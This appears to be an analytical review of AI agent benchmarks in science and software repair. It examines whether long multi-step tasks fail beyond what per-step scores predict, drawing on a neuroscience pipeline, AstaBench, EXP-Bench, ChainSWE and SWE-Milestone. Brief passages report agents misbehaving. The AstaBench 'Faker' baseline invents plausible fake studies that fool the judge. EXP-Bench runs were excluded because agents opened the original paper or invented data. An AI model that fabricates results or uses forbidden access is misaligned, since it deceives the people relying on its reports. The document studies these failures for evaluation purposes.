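In body tracking, Claude Code and Codex fell far short of the pass mark of 1. Their average scores were about 0.02, which corresponds to roughly 50 times Ctrax's error. Agents struggled because they had no labelled examples for this stage and no accuracy measure to improve, not because the pipeline was long. They had to judge from the images whether their tracker worked, and they were bad at it. In four of the eight trials where an agent revised its tracker, the version it submitted was worse than its first.

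The stage-by-stage breakdown of the residual is also undefined, because no run passed the first stage. For such cases, the navigation benchmark *I2O2I-Nav* sensibly requires evaluators to report raw counts beside the rates and not to count stages a run never reached as further failures.

Starting the full task from correct body tracking would not have fixed the calculation for Claude Code or Codex, because neither passed gait segmentation alone. Codex's zero on gait segmentation is less certain than the zero on body tracking, though, because Codex would have passed all three gait trials with twice the tolerance.

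Only Terminus-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 has a usable prediction. It passed four of the remaining six stages in every trial and each of the other two in two of three trials, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 0.44 for a pipeline that starts from correct tracking. It never attempted the full task. The researchers have released the task data as *FlyOpto D2D* (2026), which another team could use to compare the prediction with end-to-end success.

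### Three stages that did not inherit errors

The graders could score registration, keypoint tracking and behaviour classification without relying on the agent's earlier results. Registration depends on finding the arena in the original video. In the other two stages, the agent trains models on supplied data, and the graders tested those models on separate data. When the researchers replaced the agents' body tracking with correct results, the scores for these three stages did not change. Bad body tracking therefore cannot explain why those scores declined in the full runs.

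Claude Code and Codex together passed registration in five of six trials when that stage was tested alone, but in one of six runs of the full pipeline. Passes fell from six to one for keypoint tracking and from five to three for behaviour classification.

These three stages can also be treated as a short pipeline, with a predicted success rate of 0.67 for each agent, the product of the single-stage rates. None of the six full runs passed all three stages. The prediction is based on three trials per stage, so its margin of error is wide, but even if the true rate were only 0.40, six failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The product rule already accounts for the ordinary compounding of failures across stages, and the grading method excludes bad tracking, so something about the full run probably made the work itself worse.

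The decline is clearest in keypoint tracking. If the setting made no difference, a split as uneven as six passes against one would occur about 1.5% of the time. The average score (1 is again the pass mark) fell from 1.38 to 0.70 for Claude Code and from 1.36 to 0.25 for Codex.

The decline in registration depends on a strict pass mark. An agent had to meet every criterion in at least 95% of the videos, so a program that was usually accurate could still fail. Claude Code's average score fell only from 1.93 to 1.92, and Codex's from 2.00 to 1.95. If a trial can also pass when its average results are good enough, the number of passing trials falls only from five to four. The registration code from the full runs was less consistent, but not much worse.

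Behaviour classification is a partial exception to the rule that these stages used no output from earlier ones. In the single-stage test, agents trained the classifier on movement features that the researchers had already calculated. In the full run, agents had to calculate those features with their own code, which was less reliable than in the single-stage tests. A faulty feature could therefore have harmed the classifier, although the details of the failures suggest a different cause.

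### What went wrong in the long runs

In the six maximal runs, nearly half of the keypoint and walking-classifier files that agents submitted did not follow the interface in the prompt (the names and functions the grading software expects), so the graders could not test them. Agents given the same instructions in single-stage prompts did not make these basic errors. Horstmann and colleagues point out that an agent working on a single stage has only one model to submit.

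Unusable files account for much of the decline in behaviour classification. The published average and spread for Codex are possible only if two of its three classifiers scored zero, as an unusable file would. The third must have scored about 3.4, compared with an average of 1.2 when Codex did this stage alone. The agent therefore trained an excellent classifier in one run, but the zeros don't measure how good the other two were. Correcting only the file format and grading the models again would show how much of the shortfall comes from failing to follow instructions.

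Bad files do not fully explain the failures in keypoint tracking. Two of Codex's three keypoint models also scored zero, but the third could be graded and scored only about 0.74, below the pass mark and well below Codex's average when tested on that stage alone.

The agents also built simpler solutions in the full runs. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation, which it had used in every single-stage trial. This technique adds altered copies of the training images so that a model copes better with new ones. The walking classifiers lacked features calculated over a moving window of time, which every single-stage classifier had. The agents clearly knew these techniques, so a lack of component skill poorly explains why they left them out.

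Reduced effort is a better one. The table adds up the average time and output for the seven single-stage tests and compares them with one maximal run. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Seven separate stages, hours | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Full run, hours | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Seven separate stages, output tokens | 197,000 | 184,000 |
| Full run, output tokens | 89,000 | 70,000 |

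The time limits favoured the single stages, with six hours for each and 24 for the full run, but on average neither agent came close to using the full 24. Claude Code saved some time by working on one stage while a model for another trained in the background, which Codex never did. Some of the saving in tokens is also to be expected, because an agent has to learn the data formats only once in the full run. Still, agents that write less than half as many tokens for the same seven stages are probably putting less work into each.

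This makes the residual harder to interpret. The single-stage scores measure what an agent achieves when it gives one stage its full attention, so a prediction based on them assumes it will work as hard on each stage of the full task. A shortfall could then reflect how the agent divides its effort rather than whether it can combine the results. A later section covers an attempt to measure reduced effort in larger tasks as a trait. Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to difficulty managing a long task and retrieving details from a long context, but they varied neither, so both explanations remain hypotheses.

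Some failures came from the scaffold. In two of its 27 trials, Claude Code accidentally ended its own session. The agent tried to stop its analysis script by searching for running programs with the script's name. The task prompt contained that name and was part of the command that had started Claude Code, so the agent stopped itself too. One of these trials was a full run under the minimal prompt. Earlier in that run, the agent had cancelled a training job after 11 minutes, believing it had been running for more than seven hours. It had misread total processor time as elapsed time.

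### Replacing the agent's results with correct ones

The last stage depends on every stage before it, so it could fail in the full run for two reasons. The agent may have written worse statistical code than it does when working on that stage alone, or it may have written equally good code and fed it bad data. To distinguish these, Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' results with correct ones, first for body tracking alone and then for every stage before the last.

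The unchanged scores for the other stages indicate that the researchers applied these substitutions to pipelines the agents had already submitted. The substitution therefore uses clean data to test code that an agent wrote during a full run, whereas the single-stage test measures code that an agent wrote when that stage was its only task.

The score for the last stage is the share of the ten genetic lines for which an agent made every call correctly.

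| Last-stage score | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stage test | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Full run, all earlier results correct | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Full run, only body tracking correct | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Full run, nothing replaced | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Across the 12 full runs, the agents identified only one of 48 cases in which a line had a real effect. Those 48 cases imply that four of the ten lines were affected, so a script that reported no effect for every line would have scored about 0.6, higher than the agents' 0.47.

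Correct body tracking made little difference. Both agents stayed below 0.6 and still failed every trial. Their own tracking could still have been inadequate, because repairing one stage of a pipeline may change nothing if other stages are also broken. To measure how much damage the tracking does by itself, the researchers would have had to keep the agents' own tracking and correct every other stage.

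Correct results at every earlier stage raised the scores substantially, and three of the six pipelines then passed. The three measurements allow a simple split of the shortfall. If s is the single-stage score, g is the score of the full-run code with correct inputs, and f is the score in the full run, then

s − f = (s − g) + (g − f).

The first term on the right is the loss from writing worse code for this stage during the full run, and the second is the loss from bad inputs. For Claude Code, the shortfall of 0.53 consists of 0.07 from worse code and 0.47 from bad inputs (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). For Codex, the shortfall of 0.43 consists of −0.10 from the first term and 0.53 from bad inputs. The negative term means its full-run code did slightly better than its single-stage code.

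Horstmann and colleagues conclude that bad inputs explain Codex's whole shortfall, since the difference between its two scores on correct inputs is within noise. They attribute part of Claude Code's shortfall to weaknesses in its statistical code. The evidence for this second claim is thin because the whole difference comes from a single trial. The average of 0.93 combines two perfect trials with one in which the agent got two of the ten lines wrong.

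The split also applies only to the last stage. The bad inputs came from earlier stages, where the agents' work had got worse in the full run, so the second term combines ordinary component failures with the long run's effects on keypoint tracking and the other earlier stages. Separating these would require the same substitution at every stage. The researchers did part of this when they graded feature computation and gait segmentation after correcting the body tracking, but those stages still received the output of the agent's own registration and keypoint models.

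The minimal prompt gave almost the same final scores as the maximal one, 0.47 for Claude Code and 0.23 for Codex. Without a list of stages, agents merged several stages or replaced them with cruder methods, and the run that merged the most got only one line right. Horstmann and colleagues infer that the main obstacle is building the stages, because agents did no better when the prompt named them. This is plausible but weakly tested, because scores under both prompts were below what a script reporting no effects would get, leaving little room to detect any benefit from the list.

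### A step that no component test covered

The maximal prompt divides the work into nine steps, but there are only seven single-stage tests. The two extra steps are applying the trained keypoint model and the trained walking classifier to new videos. In the single-stage test for keypoint tracking, agents trained a model on small images that each showed one fly, already centred and pointing upwards. In the full run, they also had to crop these images from the video, rotate each fly to point upwards, and convert the model's predictions back into positions in the original frame. The single-stage test for gait segmentation skipped this work too, because it started with correct leg positions.

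Two of the failures that Horstmann and colleagues describe in detail happened at this point, both in runs under the minimal prompt. One agent suspected that its model placed the head at the same end of the image whichever way the fly was facing. It checked two test images and misread both. Another agent's code for rotating the images had a bug that left them visibly crooked. The agent noticed the poor alignment, blamed the flies' wings, made a change that did not help, and went on to train its model.

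These errors could also help explain why Codex's gait score was 0.30 in the full run, compared with 0.93 when tested alone, even after the researchers had corrected the body tracking. An evaluator who multiplied the seven stage scores would count this as a failure to combine stages. It could equally be a missing component test, because the researchers could have tested image preparation separately, like the other stages. With only one pipeline and two agents, we can't tell whether an agent that fails at such connecting steps here would also fail at them in other kinds of research.

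## Research benchmarks that score steps inside the full run

Horstmann and colleagues had to prepare correct inputs for the later stages of their pipeline before they could test those stages separately. Most benchmarks for research agents don't require this work, because an agent attempts a whole project in one run and evaluators then grade the parts of what it submits. This produces a step score and a project completion rate, which are usually far apart. The same results can look like ordinary compounding, a failure to combine steps, or better performance than the steps predict, depending on how evaluators average the step scores.

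### How AstaBench grades a research project

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific work, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Two of them, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, have 40 test tasks each, and every task is a complete research project in AI and language processing. One task is to find out whether prompts that work well for large language models also help small ones. The agent receives the question with a detailed description of the steps, and hands in a report, its code and any data or result files.

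Each task has a rubric that lists what a valid study must include, such as a baseline for comparison or a test of statistical significance. A language model judges, item by item, whether the agent's report, code and files show that it did the work. The step score is the average share of items satisfied. A task counts as complete only if the agent satisfies every required item, typically 10 to 15 of them. Software generated the tasks in both sets and human experts reviewed them, but only the E2E-Bench tasks went through a simplification step.

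| Agent and model | Step score, E2E-Bench | Tasks completed | Step score, E2E-Bench-Hard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 0% | 68.2% | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 5% | 64.5% | 3% |
| Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 | 62.8% | not published | 30.3% | not published |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | not published | 38.9% | not published |
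| ReAct, GPT-5 | 30.0% | not published | 42.1% | not published |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |

Panda and CodeScientist are Ai2's own research agents, while Smolagents Coder and ReAct are general-purpose scaffolds. Each set has 40 tasks, so 5% means two completed tasks and 3% means one.

To check the grading, Bragg and colleagues included Faker, which does no research but prompts a model to invent a report, code and results that look like a successful study. On E2E-Bench, Faker scored higher than the ReAct agent with GPT-5, which tried to do the work. The judge evidently accepts some steps because the text is plausible, so a step score of 70% doesn't mean that the agent properly carried out 70% of the steps.

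### Does compounding explain the low completion rates?

Bragg and colleagues attribute the near-zero completion rates to compounding. An agent that succeeds at 70% of steps should complete a ten-step task 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the time, and a 15-step task 0.5% of the time. In a set of 40 tasks, it would complete about one if each had ten steps and probably none if each had 15.

The published results are close to this. Applied to each agent's own step score, the product rule predicts that Panda and CodeScientist would together complete about three of their 160 attempts (80 tasks each) if every task had ten steps, and fewer than one if every task had 15. They completed four. There is no sign of a shortfall in these figures, and if every task had 15 steps, the agents did much better than predicted.

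But this comparison uses one average for all tasks. The error from pooling was small in the earlier two-step example, but it can be large over ten steps. Suppose an agent has a step rate of 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, so its average is still 0.7. Over ten steps it should complete 35% of the easier tasks and 0.1% of the harder ones, or 17.5% overall, but the pooled average predicts 2.8%. If the agent did complete 2.8% of its tasks, it would be finishing about a sixth as many as its step rates imply, which is a horizon residual of 1.8. An evaluator who used the pooled average would miss this shortfall, because the result would match the compounding prediction exactly.

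Bragg and colleagues' confidence intervals give a rough idea of how much their tasks differ in difficulty. Panda's average on E2E-Bench has a 95% interval of ±6.2 points over 40 tasks, so its task scores must have had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If all the tasks were equally hard and had 13 independent steps each, chance would produce a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The remaining variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.5 points in the underlying step rates, since √(20² − 12.6²) ≈ 15.5.

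A crude correction assumes that Panda's step rate was 15.5 points above its average on half of the tasks and 15.5 points below it on the other half. The table applies the same method to both agents and gives the number of tasks out of 40 that each should have completed, at 13 steps per task.

| Agent and task set | Predicted from pooled average | Predicted with task differences | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
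| Panda, E2E-Bench | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| CodeScientist, E2E-Bench | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Panda, E2E-Bench-Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| CodeScientist, E2E-Bench-Hard | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 5.9 | 4 |

The correction changes the sign of the residual. Four completions are more than the pooled average predicts and slightly fewer than the corrected figure predicts, though the difference between four and six is well within chance. Panda's zero on E2E-Bench is unremarkable if the prediction is 0.4, but would happen only about 5% of the time if the prediction is 2.8. That is weak evidence of a hidden shortfall, because it is one result out of four and depends on the assumed number of steps and a very simple model of task difficulty.

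Pooling can also make the prediction too high. When steps within a task differ in difficulty, the product of their success rates is lower than the average rate raised to the number of steps. Nine steps at 0.75 and one at 0.25 also average 0.7, which predicts a 2.8% chance of completing all ten, but multiplying the individual rates gives 1.9%. A single step that agents almost always miss could therefore explain Panda's zero without any failure to combine steps.

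### Newer results on AstaBench

These agents used models from 2025. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 2026) announced a new round of results that included GPT-5.5. The highest score on the hard set since then comes from Qiushi Engine, an agent built at Zhejiang University and run with a DeepSeek model. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, by the agent's developers Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that it had a step score of 81.6% and completed four of the 40 tasks. On 4 September 2026, the next agent on the leaderboard, Ai2's version of ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 65.5%.

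Li and colleagues list the number of rubric items in every task, so the product rule can be applied without assuming a step count. Qiushi satisfied 416 of 507 items, or 82.1%. If each item independently had that chance of success, the agent should have completed about 3.5 tasks, and it completed four. Task scores varied only slightly more than chance would predict, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points compared with about 10.9 if every item were equally likely to succeed. Correcting for this extra variation raises the prediction only to about 4.4 tasks, so the pooled average gives nearly the right answer here.

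Li and colleagues compare Qiushi's completion rate of 10% with the 3% that Bragg and colleagues reported for their best agents. The difference is four completed tasks against one. If Qiushi and Panda were equally good at completing tasks, Qiushi would still get at least four of the five completions about 18% of the time.

The grading may have changed as well. Panda's step score on the hard set was 68.2% in the 2025 paper but 56.5% on the September leaderboard, and CodeScientist's fell from 64.5% to 55.8%. Li and colleagues don't explain the drop, but they report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the entries. The most likely reason is that this newer judge is stricter. Over 13 steps, a fall from 68.2% to 56.5% lowers predicted success more than tenfold, from 0.7% to 0.06%.

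Qiushi missed items more often in some kinds of work than in others. In 11 of the 40 tasks it missed a core component of the study, such as a required module or baseline. In 16 it missed items about statistics, most often the requirement to repeat the experiment several times. Three tasks failed because of statistics alone, so Qiushi would have completed seven tasks instead of four if it had always met the statistical requirements. Other failures had little to do with the agent's skill. A task on extracting medication details from clinical text required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, neither of which Qiushi could reach from its working environment. It missed six of that task's 13 items, mostly because it lacked those two models.

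### EXP-Bench and its 0.5% completion rate

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 papers presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. An agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model compares the design, code and conclusion with the original paper's, and the evaluators run the code in a fresh environment to see whether it works.

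The paper's summary reports scores of 20–35% on individual aspects but a 0.5% success rate for complete, executable experiments. The best agent on complete experiments was OpenHands, a coding scaffold, with OpenAI's o3-mini. It met 18.4% of the design criteria and 20.3% of the implementation criteria, and scored 21.0% for its conclusions. Its code ran in 15.0% of the cases checked. The design, implementation and conclusions were all fully correct in 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.5% of tasks the code also ran.

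The fall from 20% to 0.5% is smaller than multiplying the step scores would predict. The product of the three written scores is 0.8%, and including the 15.0% for working code lowers it to 0.1%. Both products are upper limits on what the product rule would predict, because the average share of criteria met can't be lower than the share of tasks in which all the criteria were met. The agent therefore did at least as well as its step scores imply, probably because some tasks were easy in every respect. However, the 0.5% represents only two successes in 420 runs, and Kon and colleagues had already discarded runs in which the agent broke the rules, for instance by opening the original paper or inventing data.

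The most capable model in these results is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They still show how such gaps can be misread. When agents satisfy only a fifth of the criteria for each part, almost no experiment will be complete, so a low completion rate isn't evidence of an additional weakness in combining the parts.

### Why these results cannot measure integration

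The step scores in AstaBench and EXP-Bench come from the same run as the final result, so they are not component scores. If a long run makes an agent write worse analysis code, its analysis score falls, and so does any prediction of end-to-end success based on it. The loss that an integration measure should detect has then already been counted as a lack of analysis skill. In the neuroscience pipeline, the agents passed keypoint tracking every time in separate tests, but an evaluator who had seen only the full runs would have concluded that they were bad at it.

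Evaluators learn even less if they take conditional rates from the full runs, because those rates always multiply to the completion rate. The residual is then zero however badly the agent combines its work. With ordinary averages, the residual can differ from zero, but it then measures how step outcomes cluster.

Clustering can have more than one cause, and evaluators can't tell the causes apart from a single run of each task. An agent may satisfy every item because the task is easy, or miss many items because of one early problem, as Qiushi did when it couldn't reach the two models. Both widen the spread of scores between tasks. The corrected predictions for Panda and CodeScientist treat all of that extra spread as differences in difficulty, although some of it may come from one failure causing others. Several runs of each task would help, since an easy task should go well every time, while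 a chance mistake with many consequences should ruin only some runs. Evaluators would still need to test each step from a clean start to find out what the agent can do outside the long run.

### Research judgement as a missing component

A rubric can also leave out something the project needs. One of Qiushi's four completed tasks was to build a system that recognises emotions in dialogue. The system's main model had F1 scores between 0.000 and 0.066 out of 1, depending on the random starting values, so it barely worked. Qiushi reported this honestly and satisfied all 12 rubric items. A researcher might well have stopped there to ask whether the experiment could provide any evidence about the hypothesis, but no item required it.

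*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress towards answering the questions.

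The agents seem to have lacked research judgement, meaning the ability to choose experiments that would answer a question, recognise when a result is unconvincing and change direction. AstaBench tests very little of this. Its hard tasks state the hypothesis, the groups to compare and the measurements to take, and Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that this level of detail makes the tasks a weak test of generating ideas and planning. An agent could score highly on every item and still be unable to decide what to do without such instructions.

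In the invented four-step study, the product of the component scores was 0.55. Suppose the agent also has to choose a line of work that could answer the question, and it manages this one time in five. If it combines steps perfectly, it will finish 0.55 × 0.2, or 11%, of its projects. The horizon residual is ln(0.55/0.11), or 1.6. An agent that always chose a suitable line of work but ruined four out of five projects by mishandling its own earlier results would have the same residual. In general, if a project requires an ability that no component test covers, and the agent shows that ability with probability j, the residual increases by −ln(j).

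Repeating the study on more projects wouldn't reveal the mistake. Every open-ended project requires judgement, so agents with little judgement would have large residuals each time, just as agents that were bad at combining steps would.

Evaluators could give an agent an accurate account of a half-finished project, ask it to choose the next experiment, and have the original researchers grade the choice. If adding this score to the prediction removes most of the residual, the shortfall came from a missing component. Evaluators could also give the agent the original researchers' plan and have it carry out the whole project. An agent that lacks only judgement should then succeed about as often as its component scores predict, while one that can't combine steps should still fall short.

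If integration were defined to include research judgement, the residual would measure everything that a project requires and the component tests leave out, and it would shrink whenever someone wrote another test. The reason to include judgement is that deciding what to do next is part of turning separate steps into a finished study.

The July study alone does not provide a residual, because it had no separate component tests. It also covers only two questions, and authors who already have an answer may be hard to satisfy with a different one.

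In a larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to another candidate. They conclude that agents lack the habit of checking their results against the evidence and revising them when they don't hold up. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, most based on published findings in several sciences. The prompts described what was known and what remained unexplained, without suggesting a method. A judging agent then examined the files from all 800 runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Some were tied to one stage of the work, while others, such as an error spreading or a goal drifting, cut across stages.

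They attribute this weakness to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. The design only weakly supports that claim, since no model ran in more than one scaffold. They are also less confident in the labels for reasoning failures than in those for visible contradictions between files. If the diagnosis is right, though, evaluators can separately test how well an agent checks its own work, for example by giving it a flawed report with its data and asking what is wrong. Until the component scores include such a test, an agent that is bad at checking will look like one that is bad at combining steps.

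## Software repairs and robot assembly from clean and inherited states

Unlike AstaBench and EXP-Bench, several studies of coding agents and robots have tested the same steps both from a clean start and within a longer run. In the software studies, agents do much worse when building on their own earlier work than on correct earlier work, but the resulting shortfall against the product rule is much smaller than it first appears.

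### Chains of bugs in one codebase

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of real bugs, 304 in all, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain come from one project, in the order its developers fixed them, and their fixes overlap in files, functions or classes. All but three chains contain three bugs. A fix counts as correct if the bug's tests pass and no previously working test breaks.

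Each agent attempted the chains in three modes. In the clean mode, the researchers reset the code before each bug and applied the developers' fixes and tests for all the earlier bugs. In the sequential mode, the agent's earlier patches stayed in place, right or wrong, but the agent started each bug in a fresh conversation. In the third mode, the agent kept both its earlier patches and the transcript of its earlier work.

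Jin and colleagues ran seven models in one scaffold, with three ways of handling a long record: keeping the full history, replacing older parts with a summary, or passing file viewing and editing to helper models called sub-agents. Across all 21 combinations, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from clean code and 36.5% when they started from code containing their own earlier patches. The table gives both rates for each combination, with the proportional fall in brackets.

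| Model | Full history | Summaries | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1 → 49.0 (29%) | 68.1 → 42.4 (38%) | 62.5 → 35.2 (44%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8 → 41.8 (32%) | 61.8 → 39.8 (36%) | 36.2 → 21.7 (40%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8 → 45.1 (30%) | 62.8 → 33.9 (46%) | 37.8 → 23.0 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5 → 40.5 (37%) | 65.5 → 39.5 (40%) | 63.5 → 38.0 (40%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0 → 43.0 (33%) | 66.5 → 40.5 (39%) | 62.5 → 38.5 (38%) |
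| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8 → 29.6 (31%) | 50.3 → 27.3 (46%) | 48.4 → 25.0 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 → 36.5 (41%) | 61.5 → 39.5 (36%) | 61.5 → 37.2 (40%) |

The loss grows along the chain. GPT-5.5 fixed about the same share of first bugs in both modes (61.2% and 62.5%), because the modes are identical until the agent changes the code. It fixed 75.9% of third bugs when starting from clean code, but only 28.2% when starting from code it had already changed.

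The ranking of models by proportional fall doesn't follow their ranking by clean-start score. The rank correlation between the two is −0.45 with full history, −0.04 with summaries and 0.09 with sub-agents, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In percentage points, models with higher clean-start scores tend to lose more, especially with sub-agents, but they also have more points to lose.

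The order of the models also changes between setups. GPT-5.5 had the smallest proportional fall with full history and the second largest with sub-agents, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest with full history and the second smallest with summaries. If the falls reflected a fixed ability of each model, the order should be similar in all three setups. Noise could hide such an order, though, because each fall has a standard error of roughly five to eight points even if the 304 bugs are independent.

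### A prediction for the whole chain

Whole-chain success is the more informative measure for studying integration, although Jin and colleagues consider it less informative because one missed bug fails the chain. They do not combine the clean-start scores into a prediction for a whole chain, but their results contain a usable one.

They report the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug from a clean start. Each fix came from a separate run, so the chance of fixing every bug in a chain is the product of that chain's success rates. The average over chains therefore estimates the product rule applied within each task, as Peng and colleagues recommend. The table compares it with the share of chains that agents completed on top of their own patches, averaged over the seven models.

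| Setup | Fall in bugs fixed | Chains predicted | Chains completed | Horizon residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33% | 21.1% | 17.0% | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 40% | 22.0% | 18.7% | 0.16 |
| Sub-agents | 41% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 0.10 |

Across all setups, agents fixed 38% fewer bugs when working on top of their own patches, but completed only 15% fewer chains than predicted. The horizon residual is smallest in the setup where the number of bugs fixed fell most. A small shortfall is probably real, since completions were below the prediction in 17 of the 21 combinations and above it in only two. For a single model, though, the residual has a standard error of about 0.25 or more.

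The two measures diverge for GPT-5.5 with full history. Starting from clean code, it missed 94 bugs across 74 chains, so at least 54 of those chains contained just one missed bug. Starting from its own patches, it missed 155 bugs across 77 chains, which is 61 more missed bugs but only three more failed chains. Most of the additional misses were later bugs in chains that would have failed anyway, and the product rule already counts those chains as failures.

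How the researchers selected chains probably contributes to this pattern. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of its bugs from clean code, so a chain of three could include one bug that was too hard for that model. If most chains fail at a hard bug in either mode, only the remaining chains can show whether agents have difficulty combining fixes. The test would be much more sensitive if agents could usually fix each bug from clean code.

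### Which failures came from the inherited code

To see how often earlier patches were at fault, Jin and colleagues checked whether the same agent had fixed a failed bug from clean code. With full history, it had done so in 318 of 663 failures after the first bug. (The published success rates imply about 900 such failures, so the 663 may be a subset.)

This comparison overstates the damage, because agents don't succeed consistently even from the same starting point. An agent that fixes a bug in half of its attempts, whatever code it starts from, will succeed from clean code and fail from its own in a quarter of paired attempts, and each of these pairs would count among the 318. Counting the reverse cases, where the agent succeeded from its own code and failed from clean code, would help estimate how many of the 318 are due to chance. The widening gap between first and third bugs is better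 evidence that the inherited code does harm.

Where the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, omissions in earlier patches outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. In the MONAI project, the developers changed five files to fix one bug. The agent changed only the two that the bug report named and left out three supporting changes. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug.

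A developer who knew the project might have made the supporting changes. But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier bug report. Better integration would not help an agent pass those tests, because the agent lacks the necessary information. The clean starts supply some of it, since they include the developers' tests for earlier bugs as well as the fixes.

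The small whole-chain shortfall fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding from longer chains, where agents did only about one percentage point worse after their own verified work than after the developers'. Both results suggest that agents can build on their own correct code, though they do much worse when that code has errors they haven't been told about.

### Errors in the conversation

The transcript of an agent's earlier work may also affect its performance, separately from the state of the files. In ChainSWE, keeping the transcript made almost no difference on average, with 36.9% of bugs fixed compared with 36.5% without it. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving on average from 42.2% to 46.8%. A transcript contains both useful knowledge of the code and old mistakes, and their effects could offset each other.

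*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of earlier mistakes on later accuracy. The researchers gave language models a task in which each turn names entries in a supplied dictionary and the model adds their values to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at a late turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model correctly updated the previous turn's total, so a wrong earlier total did not by itself make the next answer wrong.

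Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The length of the history stayed the same, so length alone cannot explain the fall. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. That may be one reason the transcripts did so little harm in ChainSWE, where the reasoning models used medium effort.

This effect can lower component scores measured late in a long run. Like poor recovery, it can help push end-to-end success below what the product rule predicts only where an agent could still correct a mistake and finish the task.

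### Larger pieces of software work

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and inherited states over longer stretches of development. It divided the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as moving to a new version of a library. The average milestone changes about 570 lines. In the continuous test, the agent keeps working in one codebase and receives each milestone after finishing its prerequisites. In the independent test, the agent starts each milestone from the project's correct code.

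Leading models scored above 80% on independent milestones, but the best score in the continuous test was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands scaffold. The gap varied considerably between projects. It was largest in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on independent milestones and 21.1% in the continuous test.

These percentages are partial-credit scores, not success rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate recall, the share of the required new tests that pass, and precision, which falls when the agent breaks existing tests. With F tests fixed and B tests broken,

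precision = (F + 1)/(F + B + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low.

The paper's error tracing suggests that a test broken at one milestone also lowers this score at later milestones until the agent repairs it. Suppose an agent inherits 100 broken tests and then implements a milestone perfectly, passing all 17 required tests. Its precision is 18/118, or 15%, and its score is 26%. The continuous results look like a milder version of this. Recall grew at a nearly steady rate as the projects went on, while precision levelled off, so agents kept adding features but also accumulated damage to existing ones.

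The product rule does not work with partial-credit scores. An agent could score 80% by completing four fifths of the milestones and making no progress on the rest, or by getting 80% of the way through every milestone and finishing none. For a project with 14 milestones, the average here, the product rule would predict 4% success for the first agent and zero for the second.

Predicting end-to-end success would require the rate at which agents fully complete independent milestones, but Deng and colleagues publish strict completion rates only for the continuous test. The highest, 13.37% for Gemini 3 Pro, is for single milestones, so it isn't an end-to-end rate for a project either. Even with both figures, the predicted rate for a whole project would probably be too close to zero to be useful, so sequences of two or three dependent milestones would make a better test.

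The high independent scores also partly reflect how the researchers prepared the tasks. Annotators had strong agents attempt each milestone from correct code, examined the failures and added missing requirements to the instructions until leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. This is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks, but it also raises the independent scores, which makes the size of the gap hard to compare with gaps in other benchmarks.

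Reduced effort seems less important here than in the neuroscience pipeline, where agents wrote less than half as much in the full run. Around the middle of a project, agents took about 17% fewer turns per milestone than in independent tests. Deng and colleagues attribute this to agents reusing what they had learned about the code. Later, agents took more turns as they tried to repair accumulated errors.

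### A wrench, a nut and a poor grasp

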